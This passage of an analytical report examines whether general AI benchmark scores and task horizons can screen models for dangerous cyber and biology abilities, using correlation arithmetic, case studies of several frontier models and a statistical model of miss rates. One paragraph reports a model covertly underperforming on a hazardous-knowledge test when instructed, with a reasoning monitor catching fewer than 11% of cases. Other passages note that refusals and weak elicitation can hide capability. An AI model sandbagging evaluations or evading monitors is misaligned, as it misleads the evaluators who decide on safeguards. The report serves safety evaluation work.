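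WMDP is also too easy for current models. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that OpenAI's o1 scored about 87%, compared with 60% for human experts, and that the questions focus on theory. A correlation with textbook knowledge among the small chat models of 2024 is weak evidence of which of two frontier models would give better laboratory advice.

### How the same scores can give 0.88 and zero

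Eight invented models are enough to show the problem. The general score and the two biology tests all run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Released | General score | Hard virology test | Easy biology quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2022 | 20 | 6 | 31 |
| B | 2023 | 32 | 14 | 52 |
| C | 2024 | 45 | 20 | 70 |
| D | 2025 | 56 | 30 | 85 |
| E | 2026 | 70 | 45 | 96 |
| F | 2026 | 72 | 38 | 97 |
| G | 2026 | 74 | 47 | 96 |
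| H | 2026 | 76 | 40 | 97 |

When there are no ties, the rank correlation of $n$ models is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Models A to D have the same rank on the general score and the virology test, so they add nothing to the sum. Models E and H are each two places out, and F and G are each one place out, so the squares add up to 10. For all eight models the correlation is $1 - 60/504$, or 0.88. For the four models from 2026 alone, the sum of squares is still 10, but the correlation is $1 - 60/60$, which is zero.

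The disagreement among the newest models is the same in both calculations. The older models raise the correlation only because they are worse at everything. Year of release has a rank correlation of 0.94 with the virology score, so it is a better guide to virology here than the general score, at 0.88. The 0.88 does not show that general ability produces virology skill, because both could be rising with each year's spending.

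Over the whole table, a gain of one point in the general score goes with a gain of about 0.7 points in virology, so the zero does not prove that the general score is useless. The four newest models span only six general points, and the trend predicts a difference of about four points in virology between the weakest and the strongest. Their virology scores vary by nine points, so a real relationship would not be visible in such a narrow range. Whether or not the relationship is real, a general cut-off of 73 would send H to full assessment and skip E, which is better at virology.

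The four newest models all score 96% or 97% on the easy quiz, and with 100 questions a one-point gap is well within random error. A developer who relied on this quiz would conclude that the models all know the same amount of biology, but F and G score nine points apart on the hard test.

Epoch AI warns that benchmarks tend to correlate more highly when their results cover models released over a wide range of dates. Its results for METR's task horizon run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models released that far apart rank in a similar order on almost any test. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, this wide range helps explain some of the high correlations for task horizons and for the FrontierMath benchmark, even though current models do differ on them.

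Krakauer split his models by period and compared their scores on four benchmarks within each period. For eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the average correlation was 0.90 and one factor explained 92% of the variance. For the next seven models, up to September 2024, those figures fell to 0.73 and 80%. For the last group they were 0.43 and 64%.

Krakauer thinks models were starting to specialise, with reasoning models pulling ahead on mathematics and science while others stayed strong on recall. He may be right, but the last group has only four models, which he says is too few to confirm a second factor. The drop could also come from saturation, since the best models of that period were close to the maximum score on several of the tests.

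Noise in the general measure makes frontier models even harder to compare. METR (2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The errors partly cancel when METR compares two models on the same tasks, but METR still thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### Task horizons in different domains

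A task horizon is measured in time, so it can show whether two abilities are at the same level as well as whether they rise together. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. Where METR had only a model's overall score, it assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as on its own software tasks, so some estimates are rough.

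On graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which were doubling every two to six months. On METR's own software and research tasks, the horizon was about 100 minutes and was doubling about every four months. When models had to operate a computer through its screen or a web browser, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, a few minutes at most, but were growing about as fast. Horizons for self-driving were growing much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

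The growth rates were mostly similar, but the levels differed. A developer therefore can't convert a general horizon of two hours into a horizon for another ability unless that ability has also been measured. METR didn't include a hazard domain in its comparison, but it listed tests of laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) and software vulnerabilities (CVE-Bench) as possible future experiments.

In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks and found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and that this horizon was doubling about every five months. METR's 50% horizon for o3, released in April 2025, was about 110 minutes, roughly 18 times as long.

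Much of that gap probably comes from differences in how the human times were measured. Peters based many of them on the fastest team in a hacking competition, while METR uses typical times for its experts. In a later discussion, Peters agreed that this could have contributed significantly to the low figures. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) also lists single-shot testing as a limitation.

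Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, ran a larger study in 2026 with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours, and the doubling time since 2024 was 5.7 months. Peters's trend would have reached only about 18 minutes by February 2026, when METR added both models to its list, so most of the tenfold difference must be due to method.

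METR's general horizon for Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, four times the cyber horizon. But Lyptus limited each attempt to two million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's cyber horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. METR lets models use enough computation that their performance levels off, so the result with the higher limit is the fairer comparison. The real gap between cyber and general ability could be small, since 10.5 hours is well inside METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

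The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures horizons at 80% success. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the cyber horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. From METR's data, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software at the same success rate. Over a year, those rates would multiply the cyber horizon by 5.9 and the software horizon by 7.2. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty in AISI's cyber estimate. In November 2025, AISI had put the cyber doubling time at eight months, which would multiply the horizon by about 2.8 in a year.

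| Ability | Models | Success rate | Horizon | Doubling time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research | o3, April 2025 | 50% | about 110 minutes | about 4 months | METR |
| Computer use | Frontier, early 2025 | 50% | 40 to 100 times shorter than software and reasoning | similar to software | METR |
| Cyberattack | Frontier, mid-2025 | 50% | 6 minutes | about 5 months | Peters |
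| Software and research | Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | about 12 hours | not given | Cotra |
| Cyberattack, 2 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | about 3 hours | 5.7 months | The Decoder |
| Cyberattack, 10 million tokens | GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | 10.5 hours | not given | The Decoder |
| Cyberattack, 2.5 million tokens | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 16 minutes | 4.7 months | AISI |
| Software and research | Frontier since late 2024 | 80% | not given | 4.2 months | AISI |

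The cyber tests are becoming too easy to measure the strongest models, as METR's did. Even with the cap of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Both models were well above the earlier trend, but the tests can't show by how much.

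Models that score about the same on short cyber tasks can also perform differently on long ones. AISI tests models on simulated attacks against whole networks, including one with 32 steps that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on short tasks but got less far in this attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only Opus 4.5 on the long attack. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and because a model that stalls may lack planning ability more than cyber skill.

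Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found a similar split in GPT-5.3-Codex, which did well on individual security tasks but completed none of the long scenarios. Lyptus estimated the same model's cyber horizon at between three and ten hours. If a cyber horizon isn't enough to predict how a model will do in a full attack, a general horizon is unlikely to be a better predictor.

### AI research

METR's task horizon should track AI research ability best, because some of its tasks are AI research. This overlap would also partly explain any close agreement between the horizon and tests of research engineering.

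Other general scores predict METR's horizons fairly well. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, notes on a paper about Epoch AI's index, chrisg777 describes an attempt to predict the horizons from one benchmark at a time. The median benchmark explained 62% of the variation (a correlation of about 0.79), and a score built from many benchmarks did better. No benchmark shared more than 13 models with METR's list, though, so the differences between individual benchmarks were probably noise.

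A total score can also hide the fact that an ability hasn't improved. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored models on ten areas of human cognition, worth ten points each. GPT-4 got 27 points in total and GPT-5 got 57, but both got zero for storing new long-term memories, which seems important for research lasting weeks. General knowledge, which matters more for giving advice, rose only from eight points to nine.

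There seems to be no published coefficient relating a model's general score to how much useful research it does. METR's October investigation of Anthropic comes closest, but it covered only one company and measured progress with a benchmark index, so it can't serve as an independent check on such an index.

### Biology has the weakest evidence

Biology has no task horizon to compare with the general one. *BixBench3* (2026) describes existing biology benchmarks as generally short, testing either knowledge through questions and answers or isolated pieces of analysis. A horizon may not suit such tests. METR found that the best models did not do much worse on science questions that take people longer, and the 50% point has no clear meaning unless success falls as tasks get longer.

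Existing scores would allow a better comparison. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, publishes a Bio Capabilities Index that combines a model's results on several biology tests, using the same method as Epoch AI's general index. Anyone with both sets of scores could calculate how closely they correlate, for all models and for recent ones alone. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio charts biological ability against cyber ability and expects biology to follow the path that cyber has taken, but it doesn't give a correlation coefficient. The chart can't show which of Epoch AI's two worlds we are in, because both abilities could rise together in either one.

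When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model's rank depended on the test:

- On the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, it scored 52.0%, the highest of any model SecureBio had tested.
- On World Class Bio, which tests knowledge that only a handful of experts have, it scored 53.2%, behind three earlier OpenAI models. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2%.
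- On tasks for agents, such as designing DNA fragments and programming a laboratory robot, it did at least as well as GPT-5.4 but didn't set a record on any task.

Refusals account for some of this. GPT-5.2 Pro declined about 16% of the World Class Bio questions, and its 63.2% counts only the ones it answered. If refusals counted as wrong answers, it would score about 53%, level with GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on a test about dangerous human pathogens, so its high score comes from a small and possibly unrepresentative set of questions. SecureBio also reports that some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their developers added safeguards. A correlation calculated from the public versions would partly measure how often models refuse. A developer can avoid this by testing a version that doesn't refuse.

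AI models may also be improving more slowly at practical virology than at software. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8% on the virology test in 2025, when expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. A year later GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, which means the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of about 1.4. Over roughly the same time, the best general time horizon rose from about 110 minutes to 12 hours. If success rates fall with task length as steeply as METR typically finds, the odds of success on a given software task rose about fivefold.

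This comparison is rough because the 12-hour horizon is Claude Opus 4.6's and SecureBio may have changed its test conditions. If it is about right, a developer who used the horizon to judge progress in virology would have overestimated the recent gain. They would also have missed how strong models already were in 2025, when o3 outperformed 94% of the experts even though its horizon was under two hours.

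*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that Meta's *Code World Model*, which was built for coding, scored at or below open models of similar ability on tests of biological and chemical knowledge and experimental design. This is weak evidence that training on code adds little skill in biology, since it comes from only one model.

Many biology tests are also becoming less useful for telling models apart. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher says that models have exceeded expert performance in many cases and that many of the tests are "pretty much saturated".

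It is also unclear whether a model's high test score means it can help a person succeed in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) points out that most earlier biology benchmark studies asked a model single questions, which probably underestimates the help it could give over a long exchange. Even if general ability correlated perfectly with scores on such a test, a developer would not know how much help the model gives in practice.

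## How can a dangerous ability get ahead of the general measure?

A correlation across many models can have exceptions, and one exception is enough for a dangerous model to be exempted from the full assessment. Nobody seems to have published a clear case of this, partly because developers rarely run the full assessment on models they have exempted. But several partial cases show how it could happen.

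Averaging makes a general measure more likely to miss a dangerous ability. Suppose a developer's general score is the mean of 20 benchmarks, and only one tests cyber skills. If new training raises only that benchmark's score, by 40 points, the average rises by just two. Some general measures include no cyber tests. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the benchmarks behind Epoch's general index include almost no cybersecurity, so Epoch had to add 34 cyber benchmarks to build a separate index. The Frontier Model Forum advises that domain experts can identify when one of two models with similar general results has improved in a narrow, risky field.

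### Specialised training data

Biological sequence models are trained on DNA, RNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They learn which sequences tend to work in nature, and can then predict the effect of a change or propose a new sequence. Most can't answer a question in English, so a general test gives them no meaningful score. Epoch AI rates a model on its general index only if the model has results on at least four benchmarks, and warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own domain.

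OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a rare direct comparison between a sequence model and a leading general one. The task, from the company Dyno Therapeutics, was to predict how well variants of a virus shell would assemble. Gene therapies use such shells to carry DNA into cells. OpenAI scored the predictions by their rank correlation with laboratory measurements. A simple method using ESM-2, a freely downloadable protein model, scored 0.288. Astra scored 0.528 using 5,000 labelled examples and ESM's numerical descriptions of the sequences. The simple method therefore got more than half of Astra's score, even though ESM-2 can't answer exam questions. Both scores were below 0.600, OpenAI's provisional danger level for this test.

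In 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that Evo sequence models had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the viruses worked in the laboratory. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists a synthetic virus that Stanford researchers made with AI among the developments forcing companies to rethink their safety assumptions.

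This case shows that a general measure can overlook a biological ability, which is why METR's template withdraws its exemption from models trained on biological sequences. It doesn't show the measure missing a dangerous ability, because a virus that attacks only bacteria is no danger to people. Pairing sequence models with a general one doesn't yet seem to produce a dangerous result either. When OpenAI tested how well Astra could predict the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria, it gave Astra access to the ESM, Evo and Boltz families of models, and Astra still fell well short of the danger level.

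Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, make a similar argument about training computation, which US policy has used as a general proxy for danger. They point out that the Ukrainian military uses models roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models and runs them on modest hardware. A computation threshold excludes such systems, however useful they are in war. Company safety policies mostly don't claim to cover military targeting, but a threshold could also miss a small model built for biology.

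### Further training after the test

A general score describes one version of a model, and developers often continue training after measuring it. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced on 7 April 2026 and gave only to selected partners. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On those tests, an early internal version of Mythos was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version that partners received was much stronger. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that, in 3 of 10 attempts, a later version completed a simulated AISI network attack that no model had completed before.

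A month after Mythos was announced, METR added a task horizon for the early version. The partners' model was more capable, so anyone who used that figure to judge it was relying on a result from a weaker model. This would not have caused screening to miss the partners' model, because the early version was already so capable that METR added its warning about horizons above 16 hours on the same day.

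Mythos was a frontier model that kept improving. A small model heavily fine-tuned for security or virology would be harder to catch with a general measure, because its general score might hardly move. If anyone can download the model, others can fine-tune it after the developer has finished testing. There doesn't seem to be a well-documented public example of such fine-tuning producing a dangerous model, though few people would be able to publish one.

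### New tools and agent software

Agent software, also called a scaffold, gives a model tools, memory and a way to check its own work. Developers normally repeat the screen after training a model further, but better software can raise the model's ability without new training.

In one test in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, models try to make a piece of low-level machine-learning code run faster. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of expert work, and a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the standard software and 427-fold with experimental software. The second result beat Mythos Preview, which reached 399-fold with the standard software. Some of this is probably luck, since the figures are best results and the older Opus 4.5 had reached 252-fold. Still, Opus 4.6 would have fallen below a screen's eight-hour cut-off with the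 standard software and above it with the experimental software.

The known effect in cyber is smaller. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Mythos Preview gained full control of the component in 21 cases. Only one other model gained full control, in two cases with proprietary agent software and in none with ordinary software.

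### Knowledge without endurance

A model can do well on biology questions before it can complete long tasks. The clearest case is OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, which scored about twice as high as expert virologists on practical laboratory questions when its task horizon was only about 110 minutes. A developer that tested biology only in models with a horizon of at least two hours would have missed o3's ability.

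A rule based on the highest benchmark averages would probably have selected o3 for testing. Epoch AI scores it at 147 on the general index, above Gemini 2.5 Pro at about 145 and o1 at about 143. A rule based on unexpected jumps would not have selected it, because its score was close to the trend. The frontier among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the expected gain over the four months between o1 and o3 was 4.6 points, and the actual gain was 4.4.

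o3 was therefore a near miss for a task-horizon screen, while a benchmark screen would have shown its general and biological abilities rising together. No company is known to have used a task horizon to excuse a model from biology tests. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that by June 2025 the company was already strengthening its safeguards because its models were approaching the High threshold in biology.

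### Uneven gains from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results that score well, so it works best where a computer can check the result quickly. Checking whether a program broke into a target machine is quick, but finding out whether advice on a laboratory protocol was any good takes much longer. A developer that spends heavily on this kind of training should therefore expect larger gains in coding and cyber than in practical biology.

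The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra fits that expectation but doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused it. OpenAI's system card gives results for both models on tests by OpenAI and two outside organisations, Irregular and SecureBio.

| Test | What the model does | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, best of four attempts | Works out how programs function without seeing their source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
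| Sandbox Bench | Breaks through software barriers in a practice system | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Finds and exploits flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | Carries out a long simulated attack | 27% | 59% |
| ReproBAIT | Rebuilds biological AI models from published papers | 69% of published performance | 83% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Answers questions about human pathogens | 66.5% | 65.9% |
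| World Class Bio | Answers questions that only a few experts could | 67.6% | 61.6% |
| Virus-shell prediction | Predicts how well variants assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 |

Astra improved greatly on every cyber test, but its score rose on only one of the listed biology tests, which consists largely of programming. It did improve on some other biology tests, setting a new record on SecureBio's virology test and raising its score for predicting how mutations affect a human protein from 0.30 to 0.40. Still, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cyber, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement, and no single general score could have given the right rating for all three.

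### Weak elicitation in the first test

A first test is cheap partly because nobody spends weeks on elicitation, and Astra's system card shows how much refusals alone can then hide. On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on biological knowledge, Astra scored 63%, which is below OpenAI's danger level of 80%. But it had declined to answer many of them. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. If Astra knew the answers to the refused questions as often as it did for the rest, the score would be about 86%:

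$$\frac{0.633}{1 - (0.900 - 0.633)} \approx 0.86$$

On either assumption, the adjusted score is above the danger level and the raw score is below it. Models refuse less often on general tests, but other faults affect those tests too. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that a software bug had limited some models to 200,000 tokens of text at once, although they could handle a million. It reran the tests for Opus 4.6, and the corrected scores did not change its conclusions.

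Short tests can also miss abilities that take time to appear. In Irregular's tests, Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts gave Astra up to 64 helper agents and a hardened browser to attack. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it had one for the official release. The extra time and helpers probably explain only part of the difference in results, because the targets may also have differed in difficulty.

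A model could also underperform deliberately. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a test of hazardous knowledge and to hide it, and a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases. This shows that Astra can underperform covertly when instructed, but not that it does so unprompted.

### Would a general measure have caught Astra?

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, then unreleased. Under its policy, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later with restrictions on advanced cyber work.

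A fixed cut-off would easily have triggered a full assessment of Astra. METR had put the task horizon of its predecessor, Sol, at about 11 hours, and OpenAI had been treating models as High in cyber since February. In that sense, the general measure triggered six months early. But it would also have triggered a full assessment of every strong OpenAI model since then, so nobody could have used it to predict that Astra would be the one to reach the next level.

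A comparative rule, which requires new tests only if a model clearly beats the last one assessed, might not have triggered tests for Astra. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, at first gave Astra 61 points on its general index. Sol had the same score, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored five points higher, according to a passage Willison (2026) quoted on release day. On the company's index for coding agents, Astra was only two points ahead of Sol. A developer relying on either index could have concluded that little had changed.

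Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Astra level with Fable 5.1 on its general index and seven points ahead of Sol on its coding index. Both results had moved about five points in Astra's favour, plausibly because of a correction or a repeated test of Astra. If so, the first reading was a case of weak elicitation. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well models learn unfamiliar tasks, called Astra a "meaningful step change". Whether a general measure detected the improvement therefore depended on which measure was used and when it was checked.

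The timing gives little support to using general scores as an early warning. According to OpenAI's August statement, evaluations over the same few days showed major advances in both agentic coding and cybersecurity. Staff reached their conclusion about Critical capability the night before the statement was published. Coding scores might have given a few days' notice, but not weeks. Measuring a task horizon would have taken longer still, and METR published its figures for Astra only in November.

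OpenAI later used a general comparison, though to decide on safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models of "Sol capability or higher". Once staff thought Astra might be Critical, they extended this to all use of Astra with tools. The company therefore used general ability to set the minimum monitoring and the cyber finding to justify the stricter rule.

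Overall, Astra's general and cyber abilities rose together, at least on tests that emphasise coding. A comparative screen using the first Artificial Analysis score would have missed Astra, but Astra never depended on such a screen, so this was a near miss.

### Would a general measure have caught Mythos?

General and cyber ability rose together more clearly in Mythos Preview. Anthropic's version of the general index was rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analysts split the earlier period from the later one. The range is wide because most existing benchmarks were too easy for the model. But even the lowest figure means progress had sped up, so a rule that looked for unusual general progress would have been triggered.

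The cyber jump was large as well. On Epoch AI's cyber index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI scales its cyber index to rise as fast as its general one, so Mythos Preview's seven-month lead equals roughly eight points, nearly twice the gap between o1 and o3. The AI Security Institute also called Mythos Preview a step up over earlier models in an area that was already improving fast.

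The two gains probably had the same source. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and attributes its cyber skill to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. A general screen relies on this mechanism, which also suggests that a measure with many coding and agent tasks would track cyber ability better than one made of exam questions.

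But the general index could not have predicted how big the jump would be. On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks, Cheng and colleagues report 157 successes for Mythos Preview and 15 for Opus 4.6. A simple calculation shows how steady progress could produce such a leap. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and fails if any one of them fails. A model that completes each step 70% of the time succeeds overall in about 3% of attempts, while one that completes each step 93% of the time succeeds in 48%:

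$$0.70^{10} \approx 0.03 \qquad 0.93^{10} \approx 0.48$$

The score on a benchmark of single steps would rise by 23 points, while the success rate for complete attacks would be 17 times as high. A cut-off set just below the level where complete attacks become common therefore leaves very little margin for error.

Biology scores rose much less. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on Anthropic's two long virology tasks, compared with 0.79 and 0.91 for Opus 4.6. The gain on virology troubleshooting was larger, from 0.483 to 0.574. A general screen would have correctly triggered cyber tests, and would also have triggered biology tests for a model that was only somewhat better at biology than its predecessor.

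Some of the excitement about Mythos was also about its ability to find software flaws, which earlier models may already have had. Epoch AI considers only its ability to build attacks using those flaws a clear leap. Serious vulnerabilities reported across 21 organisations were 262% above the 2025 average in May, but spending on finding them had also risen sharply. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

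General and cyber ability rose together in Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5, as they had in Mythos Preview. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had trained, and Epoch AI found it modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests. The early version of Mythos Preview remains the only near miss.

### Misuse of cheap models below the frontier

Attackers don't need the best model available. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or buying illicitly resold access to other models. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not a new kind of attack. It thought good security practice would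 prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

Some of these open models could well score below a frontier cut-off. A general score also leaves out price, and an attacker with many possible targets can sometimes do more damage per dollar with a weaker model. Suppose a leading model breaks into a poorly defended system in half of its attempts, at $50 per attempt, and a cheap model succeeds in 5% of attempts, at $1 per attempt. With $1,000, the attacker gets about 10 successes from 20 attempts with the leading model, or about 50 successes from 1,000 attempts with the cheap one.

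Small models may also be better at some cyber tasks than their general scores suggest. Epoch AI cites a claim by the startup AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. If true, this would weaken the case for exempting small models from cyber tests. However, recognising a flaw in a selected piece of code is probably much easier than finding it in a whole program.

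The British report describes real harm, but it doesn't show that a general screen missed a dangerous ability. It does not establish that any of the open models had reached a capability threshold, and those thresholds concern severe attacks, not a larger number of ordinary ones. Some attackers used resold access to models that the developers may have tested fully. It is fairer to describe the harm as misuse that general screens were not designed to catch.

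That could change quickly if developers define the cut-off relative to the frontier. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models with Mythos-level cyber abilities to become widely available in 6 to 12 months, a window that opened in November. A developer could then exempt a model from testing because it is well behind the best models, even though its cyber abilities match those that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April.

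| Case | General measure | Specific ability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological sequence models | No usable score | Some can predict or design sequences | Blind spot, without a demonstrated dangerous ability |
| o3 and virology, April 2025 | Horizon of about 110 minutes, but a leading benchmark score | About twice the expert average on laboratory questions | Near miss for a two-hour horizon, rose together on benchmarks |
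| Mythos Preview and cyber, April 2026 | General index rising unusually fast | About seven months ahead of the cyber trend | Rose together, with a near miss if testing had stopped at the early version |
| Astra and cyber, August 2026 | Level with Sol on one index at first, then higher | First model that OpenAI rated Critical | Rose together on coding, near miss on the first index score |
| Cheap open models, autumn 2026 | Probably below the frontier | More frequent attacks of familiar kinds | Real misuse, but no demonstrated miss |

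### The case for general screens

These cases support the main argument for general screening, because the best-documented jumps in cyber and biology came in o3, Mythos Preview and Astra, which were all at or near the general frontier when they appeared. A developer that used a fixed benchmark cut-off at the level of the previous year's best models would have fully tested all three. Any failures would have come from poor choices in how the screen was set up, such as using a horizon cut-off for biology, comparing a model with the last one on a single noisy index, or testing only an early version.

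Developers and outside testers mostly test the strongest models, so that is where they find dangerous abilities. If a weaker model had jumped ahead in virology, quite possibly nobody would have run the test that would reveal it. The record of known jumps would look much the same whether weaker models rarely make such jumps or are rarely tested for them.

Tests that also cover models behind the frontier are better evidence. In AISI's comparison of open models with older Claude models, neither DeepSeek V4-Pro nor GLM-5.2 had moved ahead of the frontier in cyber. The risk that a general score understates an open model's ability may also be smaller than it seems, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to do well on benchmarks. But the cyber evidence covers only a few models, and there seems to be no comparable public series of tests for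 biology.

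## Where should the cut-off be set, and how often should the screen be repeated?

A lower cut-off catches more of the dangerous models but also sends more harmless ones to full assessment. The best cut-off depends on how closely general ability tracks the dangerous ability, how much harm a missed model would do, how fast models improve between screens, and how often the full assessment fails. Developers know none of these precisely. The numbers in the calculations below are illustrative unless a source is named.

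### How many dangerous models fall below the cut-off

Suppose each model has a general score, $X$, and a true level of some dangerous ability, $Y$. Both follow a bell curve and are measured in standard deviations from the average model. They are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, so models with dangerous ability $y$ have an average general score of $\rho y$. A model is dangerous if $Y$ is above 2, which is true of about 2.3% of models. It gets the full assessment if $X$ is above 1, which is true of about 16%.

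Among models with the same dangerous ability $y$, general scores spread around $\rho y$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The chance that such a model falls below the cut-off is

$$P(X<1 \mid Y=y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1-\rho y}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$. Take a typical dangerous model, with $y = 2.4$. At a correlation of 0.9, its expected general score is 2.16 and the spread is 0.44, so the cut-off is 2.7 spreads below the expected score and the chance of a miss is about 0.4%. At a correlation of 0.6, the expected score is only 1.44 and the spread is 0.8. The cut-off is then just over half a spread below, and the chance of a miss is 29%.

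The miss rate is the average of this chance over all dangerous models, with each level of $y$ weighted by how common it is:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{1}{1-\Phi(2)}\int_2^\infty \varphi(y)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-\rho y}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right)dy$$

Here $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve.

| Correlation | Dangerous models missed | Dangerous models among those skipped | Full assessments that involve a dangerous model |
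|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 1 in 3,400 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 1 in 440 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 19% | 1 in 190 | 12% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 1 in 120 | 10% |
| 0 | 84% | 1 in 44 | 2% |

The miss rate rises about thirtyfold as the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.6, but the last column hardly changes. A developer that trains 50 models and fully tests eight of them would expect to find about one dangerous model in either case, so it can't judge from its own test results whether its screen is excellent or poor. Random checks on skipped models would eventually reveal the difference, but at a correlation of 0.6 the developer would need to check about 360 of them for a 95% chance of finding even one dangerous model.

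Lowering the cut-off reduces the miss rate but sends more models to the full assessment. At a correlation of 0.6, a cut-off at the average score reduces the miss rate from 30% to 4%, but half of all models then need the full assessment. Lowering the cut-off to half a standard deviation below average reduces the miss rate to 1%, but nearly 70% of models then need the assessment.

Measured correlations fall on both sides of this range, with 0.88 for hazardous biology knowledge among small chat models and much lower figures among models released close together. The joint normal assumption also makes the screen look better than it is, because it leaves out models built for one domain. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 for most models, but one dangerous model in ten is a specialised one whose general score is unrelated to its dangerous ability. The screen would miss 84% of these specialised models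 and 1% of the other dangerous ones, or about 9% overall. Nearly all the misses would be specialised models, so a separate rule for them would help more than a lower cut-off for every model.

### What a full assessment is worth

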